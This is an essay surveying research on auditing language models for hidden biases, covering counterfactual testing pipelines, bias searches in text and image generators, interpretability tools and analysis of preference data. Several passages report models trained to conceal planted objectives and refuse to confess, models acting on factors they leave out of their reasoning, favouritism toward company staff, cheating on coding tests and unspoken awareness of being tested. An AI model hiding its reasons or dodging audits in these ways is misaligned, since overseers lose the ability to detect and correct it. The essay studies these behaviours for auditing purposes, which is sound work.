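An auditor who can run a model can edit an application and see whether the decision changes, but someone has to choose what to edit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make that choice. Its pipeline takes a set of applications, proposes traits that might affect the decision, writes counterfactual pairs for each trait and runs the statistical tests, so nobody has to list the traits first.

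The pipeline looks for what Arcuschin and colleagues call unverbalized biases, which are factors that a model acts on but never gives as reasons. Developers hope to catch bad decisions by reading a model's chain of thought, but that fails if the decision depends on a factor the model leaves out.

### From a set of applications to a list of traits

The team tested seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The models had to reason step by step and then accept or reject each applicant.

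The pipeline first sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and lists traits that could influence a decision. It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test, so these traits are guesses. For each trait, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an application and one for removing it. Across the three tasks, o3 proposed 647 traits, and 556 remained after the pipeline removed duplicates.

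A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the instructions and writes the two versions of each application. GPT-5.2 then checks a sample of the pairs for differences other than the intended trait, and the pipeline drops a trait if too many of its pairs have such differences.

The next filter removes any trait that the model under test cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications. The pipeline later applies the same limit to the pairs in which the verdict changed.

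### Testing the pairs

The pipeline then uses McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications, each in a formal and a casual version. It approves only the formal version in 42 pairs and only the casual version in 18, and it gives both versions the same verdict in the other 940. The effect size is (42 − 18) / 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points.

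If style made no difference, the 60 changed verdicts should split about evenly. The test measures how far they are from an even split:

(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 576 / 60 = 9.6.

A value of 9.6 or more would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). That would be strong evidence about a single trait chosen in advance. But if the pipeline has tested 50 traits, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the result narrowly misses it. A split of 43 against 17 would have passed. With twice as many applications and the same proportions (84 against 36), p would be about 0.00001.

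This test can miss a trait that helps some applicants and hurts others. If 30 verdicts change one way and 30 the other, the statistic is zero, even if the trait caused all 60 changes. A model that favoured women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs could therefore look neutral. The hiring task used only one job description, so it could not reveal such a pattern.

Testing every trait on every application would be expensive, so the pipeline starts with 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. Each extra look at the data raises the risk of a false positive, so the early thresholds are much stricter. If the final threshold is 0.001, a trait needs a p-value of about 0.000003 to pass at the halfway point. The pipeline also drops traits with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost about $5,000 in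 model fees, or $97 for each bias it reported.

### What the search found

The pipeline reported 52 unverbalized biases. The effect sizes below are in percentage points, and the ranges cover different models and different versions of the same edit.

| Task | Applicants favoured | Models (of 7) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
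| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Writers of fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writers | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities. Leaving out Grok, Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 gender findings and 21 race findings. Many of these are different versions of one edit tested on the same model, so the number of independent results is smaller. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence of this. An earlier study by Karvonen and Marks had found the gender and race effects by hand on the same CVs.

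Only six of the 52 findings concern traits outside the usual lists, although the method was meant to go beyond them: one for Spanish, three for fluent English and two for formal writing. The wording of the request may partly explain this, because o3 was asked to look especially for factors that should not affect the outcome, with protected attributes as the first example.

The Spanish effect appeared in QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, although the job didn't require Spanish. To see whether the model valued languages in general, the team added fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 CVs and tested four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German had little consistent effect, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. Spanish may therefore work partly as a proxy for ethnicity, but the samples were small and none of these results remained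 statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

The effect of formal writing is also hard to interpret. In one pair, an applicant asks Gemma 3 27B for a $73,937 loan to pay for a holiday. The casual version says the applicant wants to relax and have a good time, and Gemma rejects it, calling the purpose a red flag. The formal version describes a "much-needed" holiday for the applicant and their family, and Gemma approves it. Only the formal version mentions the family and the need, and either might matter to a loan officer.

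### Biases that a model admits to

The pipeline discards any trait that a model openly cites in its reasoning, however large the effect. Some of the discarded effects were much larger than any in the table. Changing a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and adding a statement about taking online courses raised it by 18. Fluent English raised acceptance by 2.1 to 4.8 points in loan decisions, where the models rarely mentioned it. When the team tested it in hiring, it raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning.

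The discarded traits may be reasonable grounds for a decision, and anyone who reads the model's reasoning can see them. But an employer who doesn't read thousands of chains of thought won't notice them. An auditor who wants to know everything that influences a model's decisions should keep these traits as well as the final list.

The same filter largely explains why Grok 4.1 Fast had only three unverbalized biases, two about race in hiring and one about gender in loans, and none in admissions. Grok's responses mention applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models' responses do. In admissions, 67.5% of its responses to the original applications mentioned a possible minority background, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It guessed from one applicant's name that she was from a minority and wrote that she "adds diversity value". The pipeline therefore removed 69 of the 79 admissions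 traits before testing them on Grok.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that Grok is more transparent than the other six models but has similar underlying biases. Grok's comments about diversity support this conclusion for admissions, where it treats minority status as an advantage. The statistical support is weaker. The other six models had unverbalized biases on 30 traits, and Grok shared three of them. The pipeline dropped ten of the remaining traits because Grok mentioned them and the other 17 because the effect was not significant. The study did not measure how much the traits removed before testing changed Grok's decisions.

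In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Under the study's definition, dismissing a trait still counts as citing it. A model could therefore mention race, deny that it matters and act on it anyway, and the search would not flag it. It is also easy to make a model act on an influence without mentioning it. When the team told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a Republican and to hide this in its reasoning, it never mentioned the role, but its answers shifted at least as much as when it was free to mention it.

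The filter relied on GPT-5-mini to judge whether a response cited a trait, and it agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 examples. Most of its errors were false detections, which remove real biases from the results. The exact 30% limit mattered less, because the audited models tended to mention a trait either very often or hardly at all.

### Planted biases and repeated runs

The team tested whether the pipeline could find biases they had planted in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 traits, they instructed the model to approve loans for applicants with the trait and reject the others, or the reverse. In half of the 80 tests, they told the model to keep this preference secret, and in the other half they told it to explain the preference openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), each in the right direction, and correctly discarded all 40 open ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%.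 In the six misses, GPT-5-mini incorrectly classified the trait as one the model had cited.

This was an easy test. The instructions were "always approve" and "always reject", which should shift decisions far more than the few points in the table. The 20 traits also came from the pipeline's earlier proposals, so the test could not show whether the pipeline would generate them.

The team estimates that 1,600 pairs are enough to reliably detect an effect of 4.6 percentage points if a fifth of the verdicts change and the significance threshold is 0.001. The pipeline would usually miss an effect of two points, so a short list of findings is weak evidence that a model has few biases.

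Repeated runs agreed fairly well. The team ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of the same model. A gender bias appeared in all five runs, biases in favor of fluent English and formal tone in four, and a bias in favor of ethnic minorities in two. No two runs found the same bias in opposite directions. False alarms should also be rare. The correction limits the chance of any false finding to about 5% in each run, so if none of the models had a bias, about one of the 21 runs in the main study would be expected to report one.

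Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because strict thresholds exclude borderline results. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the effects of the ones they found. A trait is more likely to pass a strict threshold when chance has exaggerated its effect, so the published sizes may well be too high.

Only 35 of the 52 findings have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which seems to contradict their very small p-values. The intervals come from a formula for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores that each application appears in both versions. Intervals that accounted for this pairing would be narrower, so the p-values are the better guide here.

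### Did the trait change the verdict, or the edit?

Some traits are almost impossible to change without changing others. The purity check removed 235 of the 556 proposed traits (42%), including 65% of those proposed for hiring. For instance, GPT-4.1-mini shortened CVs by cutting achievements and past duties, so a preference for the longer version could have been due to the extra evidence rather than the length. When it replaced a prestigious university with a community college, it often also changed a bachelor's degree to a two-year associate degree. Edits meant to make an applicant seem older also added years of experience.

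Dropping these traits was the right decision, but it means the pipeline cannot test for bias based on CV length, school prestige or age in hiring. Some impure pairs also get through, such as the one about a loan for a family holiday. One of the researchers graded 75 pairs by hand on a five-point scale, and 80% of the grades were within one point of GPT-5.2's.

Even a clean edit changes the text, and models can react to almost any change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap, and the model changed 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They argue that researchers should compare every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words.

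Yang and colleagues then reanalysed the MedPerturb data, which had suggested that gender and language style sway models more than clinicians. When they used the paraphrases as a baseline, only five of 120 tests were significant, all of them for colourful wording in the smaller of two models. This considerably weakens the earlier finding, although the data covered only 100 cases and paraphrasing a medical case may change its meaning. The method did find a real effect in a larger set of biographies, where making the person female slightly but consistently moved the model's guess from professor towards nurse.

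The objection applies less to McNemar's test, which compares how many verdicts change in each direction. If a model is merely unstable, its verdicts should change about equally often each way. But the two versions may differ consistently in some incidental feature, such as detail or warmth, which could push the verdicts in one direction. Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare their edits with paraphrases.

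One of the researchers' own checks suggests that a trait their pipeline flags doesn't necessarily have a larger effect than one it doesn't flag. They rewrote the pairs for nine traits three times and ran them on Gemma 3 12B without the usual filters. The four traits that the pipeline had flagged in earlier runs, such as gender and Spanish, raised acceptance by 1.6 points on average. The five it had not flagged, which included Microsoft Office skills, a professional email address and willingness to relocate, raised it by 2.0 points, though an employer could defend considering some of these.

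Whether a search finds a bias can also depend on which edit it uses. The hiring search included six versions of the gender edit, which changed pronouns, first names or a job title, and only one of them produced an unverbalized bias in Gemma 3 27B. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a much larger study by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts. They found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and that the size and even the direction of a bias could depend on the cue.

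No independent team appears to have rerun the whole pipeline. The closest check is *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. After correction for multiple testing, none of its 36 planned comparisons showed a difference by race or gender. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 points less often than white ones (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2), whereas Arcuschin and colleagues had found advantages of about three to five points.

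The newer models may be more even-handed, but Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 applicant profiles for each task. If most of these were clearly strong or clearly weak, a name could rarely change the decision. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, while Arcuschin and colleagues required it. The race effects of 2025 may no longer hold in current models, but this study is not enough to rule them out.

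Vohra and Ravikiran also found a practical problem with testing unlisted traits. When they showed the models four applications side by side that differed only in race or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked the purpose of the hobby comparisons, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Equal ranks were a sensible answer because the instructions allowed ties, but this kind of comparison can't reveal whether a model would favor applicants with one hobby over those with another in ordinary use. Showing one application at a time, as the pipeline does, makes the test less obvious.

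### Searches of stories

The pipeline needs a decision to measure, such as an approval or a rejection, but many uses of a language model don't produce one. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, instead looked for biases in short stories. They asked models to write about characters of a given gender, race or religion in 87 places, such as a school. Each model wrote more than 29,000 stories for each version of the instructions, counting only those about pairs of characters.

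A second model lists each character's main qualities and splits compound descriptions into single ones, and software merges those that mean the same thing. The framework then looks for qualities that are more common in one group than in another. If a quality appears in n of a group's N lists, its score for the group is

(n − the lowest count for any other group) / N.

The framework keeps a quality if the score is above zero and the quality's frequency differs significantly between groups (p < 0.05). It then discards qualities that are true by definition, such as "female" for women. The remaining associations included Black characters as successful entrepreneurs and Asian characters as people who struggle to communicate.

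The score is a weak filter when there are more than two groups. Suppose four groups have 100 lists each, and a quality appears in 30, 29, 28 and 10 of them. The first three groups score 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, so the framework links the quality to all three, although only the fourth is unusual. The significance threshold of 0.05 is also loose for a search this large. If the groups did not differ, about 50 of every 1,000 qualities would pass the statistical test.

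Pan and colleagues' story method starts with a fixed list of groups but doesn't specify which qualities to look for. It can therefore find an unexpected stereotype about Asian people, but it would not discover that a model writes unflattering stories about people who went to a vocational school unless an auditor had thought to add that group to the list. Arcuschin and colleagues instead choose the outcome in advance and leave the traits open.

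### Searches of pictures

Image generators have a similar problem, because a short request leaves most of the picture unspecified. OpenBias, which D'Incà and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a set of captions. A language model proposes possible biases for each caption, such as the person's gender or age. The generator then produces images, and a third model answers questions about them. If nearly all the pictures for a caption show men, OpenBias reports a gender bias.

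Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) point out in *MineTheGap* that the questions OpenBias asks about generated images can miss what the images show. For a caption about a person holding a hot dog, OpenBias asked about the person's gender and age, but some of the images contained no person. Their method, which needs neither captions nor a list of biases, searches for the prompts that produce the least varied images.

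A language model writes 15 more specific versions of each request, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor", and the image generator makes 15 images from the original request. A model that compares text with images then measures how well each version matches each image. The generator has left possibilities out if several versions match none of the images, and it has added something nobody asked for if several images match none of the versions.

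The search starts with 15 image requests and keeps the five that produce the most biased images. It then adds two variations of each and five new random requests, and repeats the process. After many rounds, this revealed that one generator always put a dog on grass and another always showed violets in close-up. In a separate example, several generators drew nurses mostly as women, which an ordinary audit might have found, but one also made nearly all of its nurse pictures black and white.

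When volunteers compared the images from these requests with images from random ones, the majority judged the random set more biased in only four of 40 comparisons. On a test with known gender gaps between occupations, the method's ranking correlated at 0.72 with the real figures, compared with 0.64 for OpenBias. Another later method, *AutoDebias* (2025), reports finding up to 98.7% of general biases, but people had chosen the test images because they clearly showed the bias.

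Image classifiers need a different approach because they take pictures as input instead of generating them. Classifier-to-Bias, a method from 2025, starts with a written description of the classifier's task. A language model proposes biases and writes captions to illustrate them. The software then retrieves pictures that match the captions and checks whether the classifier does worse on some than on others. The method needs no labelled pictures, but like OpenBias, it depends on the language model's proposals.

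### Traits that the searching model never proposes

The main objection to all these methods is that they can test only the traits a language model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their pipeline generates its ideas from 30 applications, about 1% to 2% of each dataset. If 2% of CVs mention some unusual hobby, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Clustering makes the sample more varied than a random one, but doesn't guarantee that it includes rare traits.

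The instructions narrow the search further by asking o3 for high-level concepts that apply to many applications. This makes o3 less likely to suggest something as small as a double space, although Gourabathina and colleagues found that extra spaces change medical advice. The pipeline also tests one trait at a time, so it can miss a bias against a particular combination of traits. If the searching model learned from much the same text as the model under test, it may treat the same things as normal.

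Asking a model for more proposals helps only up to a point, because auditors then have to shorten the list. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) had GPT-4o read image captions and suggest traits that might bias models that answer questions about pictures. It suggested 12,848 traits and rated the social impact of each from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 3,857 that scored above 3. This kind of filter could easily drop a bookshelf in the background, which has no obvious social impact until somebody finds that it changes applicants' scores. *Open-DeBias* (2025), which used a similar method to build a test for question answering, found that some of the categories its model proposed were redundant or overlapping.

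The simplest response is to add traits by hand, which the pipeline allows and the team did for French, German and Mandarin. Applicants and the people who work with them may suspect biases that a language model would not suggest, since their blind spots are probably different. In Twitter's bias bounty, for example, outsiders tested age and Arabic script, which the company had left out of its own study.

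Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest an evolutionary search, which *MineTheGap* already does for images. For hiring, the search could keep the traits with the largest effects, vary them and test the new versions. If a formal tone helped an application, the search might then try longer words, fewer contractions or a more formal greeting to find which of these helps. Each round adds tests, and so more chances for an effect to appear by chance, so the auditor should retest the final traits on applications the search has not used.

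A model that chooses its own next test may also neglect tests that could prove it wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had 11 language models try to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. The models often proposed examples that fitted their current guess instead of ones that might disprove it. Prompting them to consider counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. A model that suspected a preference for formal writing might likewise keep testing formal letters and never check whether length explained the result. The pipeline by Arcuschin and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it fixes the list of traits to test before testing begins.

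A more promising approach is to draw the hypotheses from the model's outputs. An auditor who sees the verdicts as well as the applications can look for patterns in the verdicts instead of guessing what matters. Searches of reward models already work this way. *RewardExplainer*, for example, found that one reward model favoured prestigious-sounding language and precise statements of uncertainty.

An auditor could search for unlisted biases in a hiring model by giving a language model 100 accepted and 100 rejected CVs and asking how they differ. Many of the differences would be legitimate or due to chance, so the auditor would still need to test each one on fresh CVs and on counterfactual pairs, which are CVs that differ only in that feature. The method also works only if the bias leaves a visible pattern. An effect of two percentage points would change about two verdicts in 100, far too few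 to notice by reading the CVs.

None of these replies measures how much a search misses. The planted-bias check could have measured this, but its 20 traits came from the pipeline's own list. In a harder version, outsiders would secretly plant their own preferences, such as one for applicants who keep bees, and count how many the search proposed.

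## What can a model's internals, training data and live traffic reveal?

An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers depends on a person or another model guessing the right trait to test. An auditor with more access can get ideas from the model's internal calculations, its training data, or its conversations with real users. Most of these ideas still need testing with counterfactual pairs.

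### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token and uses them to predict what comes next. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. If a model infers from a letter's style that the writer is poor, its activations may contain that guess even if the model never writes it down. A person can't read the guess directly from the numbers.

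A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler model that breaks activations into more readable parts. It learns a large set of features, each of which is a fixed pattern of numbers, and approximates any list of activations as a weighted sum:

activations ≈ s₁ × pattern₁ + s₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while keeping all but a few of the strengths (s₁, s₂ and so on) at zero, which is why the method is called sparse. Researchers or a language model then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and label the feature, for example as "AI regulation".

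Suppose a feature labelled "private schools" is strongly active just before a model accepts or rejects a CV. That gives the auditor a trait to test, even if it wasn't on anyone's list of possible biases. The activation alone doesn't show that the school affected the decision, because a model's activations also represent many facts that play no part in what it decides.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, often seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In one image model, the same neuron reacted to pictures of cats' faces and of cars seen from the front. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this problem was misread and that most neurons are understandable on their own. If so, auditors could study the model directly, without worrying that the autoencoder had failed to learn the feature they needed.

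### The 2025 auditing exercise

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's biases, so researchers test auditing tools on models with biases they planted themselves. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden tendency to please reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it was made. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

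Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes on this model depended heavily on access to its training data. When researchers later had AI agents repeat the audit, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search for those documents. That would be a serious weakness for finding natural biases, since training data will rarely include a study that describes them.

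Another method compares a model's predictions before and after fine-tuning and looks for the words that became more likely. *Diff Mining* (2026) applied this method to the same model and found "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that featured in one of the invented preferences) and "AI", which pointed to what the preferences had in common. An abstract published by the research programme MATS reports that the method found more than a third of the biases planted in test models without any targeted questions. A word list works well when a bias is about a particular word, but a preference for formal writing might slightly raise the probability of many ordinary words, which would be much harder to recognise.

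### Which tools work best on planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous, because a real auditor would have to check all ten.

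Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%by having another model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it. It saw features related to AI governance, so it asked about that topic. With each of three other tools, however, the agent found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

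One planted behaviour closely resembled the biases that concern ordinary users. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that read activations helped. It did better by having the model write the *user's* side of the conversation. Many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent introduced itself as someone from different AI companies and saw the favouritism. In versions of the model with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. This technique could also draw traits to test in a CV or chatbot audit from the audited model itself.

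The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. The agent caused some of the failures. In two thirds of the runs where it had a plain text-completion tool, it never used it. In another case, features about programming competitions suggested that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

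Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its activations, while a preference that built up throughout training may be spread more widely. Weak biases are also harder to detect than strong ones. An agent can notice flattery in a few conversations, but it would need more than a thousand comparisons to establish a two-point difference in loan approvals.

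### Translating activations into sentences

A newer Anthropic tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed set of features. One copy of the model receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't grade the description directly, but they can grade the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure its quality as

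1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

They then gave the tool to AI agents auditing the model from the 2025 exercise. The agents could identify the root cause without any of the model's training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text did not help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in an unsuitable recipe, read the tool's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. But agents with the tool did not uncover significantly more of the individual biases. The tool was more useful for explaining odd behaviour that an agent had already provoked than for finding new examples.

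The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that was not in the passage. General themes are more reliable, particularly when they recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. An auditor who reads "the applicant attended a rural school" in a description should therefore check the CV before drawing any conclusion from it.

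The tool has helped trace at least one bias that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The model replied in Russian to one English message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model had wrongly inferred from subtle cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then suspected faulty fine-tuning data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the request into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are strong evidence of the cause, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report retraining the model without them.

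A model's activations can reveal what it has inferred about the person writing, including their gender or occupation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models answered less accurately when the prompt described the user as a non-native speaker. By reading activations, an auditor could check whether a model infers the same thing from a few unusual phrases when the prompt doesn't describe the user.

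Descriptions of a model's activations could also show whether it suspects that it is being audited. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, such descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned the suspicion in writing. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if even one showed suspicion. Rewriting the questions to look more like real requests tended to reduce the suspicion, so an auditor could use the same check to make counterfactual pairs more realistic.

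Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes the chain of thought a poorer guide to their decisions. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

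### Describing what raters reward

Before training a model, developers can look for unwanted preferences in the comparisons that teach a reward model which answers people like. Reading hundreds of thousands of comparisons is impractical. Developers can instead count features chosen in advance, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery, but this misses any feature nobody thought to count.

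Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe such data automatically. They first convert the two answers in each comparison to embeddings and subtract one from the other, which leaves a list of numbers representing how the answers differ. A sparse autoencoder breaks that difference into features. It has only 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any one comparison. A language model then reads five comparisons in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, and a second model checks the description against 300 others. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the choice:

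chance that people prefer answer A = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length),

where σ is the curve that reward models use to turn scores into probabilities. The length term keeps a feature from getting credit just because it makes answers longer.

They applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found, with the change in how often an answer wins, in percentage points:

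| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps over abstract advice | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The datasets often conflict. Users of LMArena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, reward an informal tone, while raters for the PRISM dataset marked it down. Developers commonly mix several datasets, so a chatbot's tone may depend partly on the proportions.

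The sustainability result illustrates how a preference can appear in the data even if no rater holds it. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on this data might still learn to penalise any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the question is about the environment, but they did not test this.

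The researchers did run an experiment on the preference against refusals. In many LMArena comparisons, one answer rightly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and people usually chose the one that complied. When the researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Its other scores hardly changed. The regression measures only correlation, but this experiment shows that the comparisons it identified affect what a reward model learns.

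The features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn from the choices, leaving a good deal undescribed. They also describe only the answers, not the person asking. If raters preferred curt answers to informal questions and detailed answers to formal ones, the two effects could cancel out in a single average. Finding such a bias would require a separate estimate for each style of question.

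### Summarising conversations without reading them

A company can also study what its model does with real users. OpenAI could count goblins in ChatGPT's answers once it knew to look for the word, but most biases aren't tied to a single word. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name that looks for patterns nobody has specified. A language model briefly summarizes an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts see these instead of the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio placed 94% in the right category.

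Clio revealed a bias in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which are separate from Claude and flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations that the classifiers flagged often but Claude rated harmless. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because these contain many personal details and resemble attempts to track someone. They also often wrongly flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. An audit of protected categories would not include people who play the game. The method can miss any bias that Claude shares with the classifiers, because the team treated Claude's ratings as correct.

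Analysts can also colour Clio's map by the share of refusals, which could show that a model refuses one topic or language more than another. Biases against kinds of people are harder to see, because Clio doesn't support analysis by location and a conversation rarely states the user's education or income. An analyst could have a model label each user's writing as formal or informal, but the two groups probably ask for different things, so a gap in refusals could come from the requests rather than the writing style. Making counterfactual pairs from real requests could help. A related approach, replaying real conversations and simulating deployments, measures misbehaviour more accurately, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*.

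To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, which also limits the search. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private information might be extracted from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. At that minimum, Clio would discard a topic that made up 40 of 100,000 sampled conversations, or 0.04%. Anthropic lifts this restriction for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. The published findings also leave out business customers, who are the most likely to use Claude to screen applicants. Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent.

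### Who gets this access

Outsiders can do some of this work on open models. Anthropic has released its code for natural language autoencoders and trained versions for several open models, and the seven preference datasets are public. For ChatGPT or Claude, only the developer has the activations, the training data and the full record of conversations. Even the text-completion tool that did best in *AuditBench* requires bypassing the chat format, which commercial services usually don't allow.

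Companies have reasons besides privacy to keep usage data closed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the data could reveal information about a company's customers to competitors, which discourages companies from publishing it even when doing so would be in the public interest. Anthropic has since released a dataset for independent researchers, listed on its *Societal Impacts* page. A company that releases such data still decides which facts about its users outsiders can study.

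## Is it wrong or unlawful to disadvantage people for a trait no law protects?

Suppose a bank's language model rejects a casually written loan application that it would have approved in formal prose. Arcuschin and colleagues found this kind of preference in two of the seven models they tested. Refusing the loan for that reason is usually lawful, unless the applicant can connect informal writing with a protected category. People disagree more about whether it is wrong, partly because lenders and employers have to choose between applicants somehow.

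### Closed and open lists

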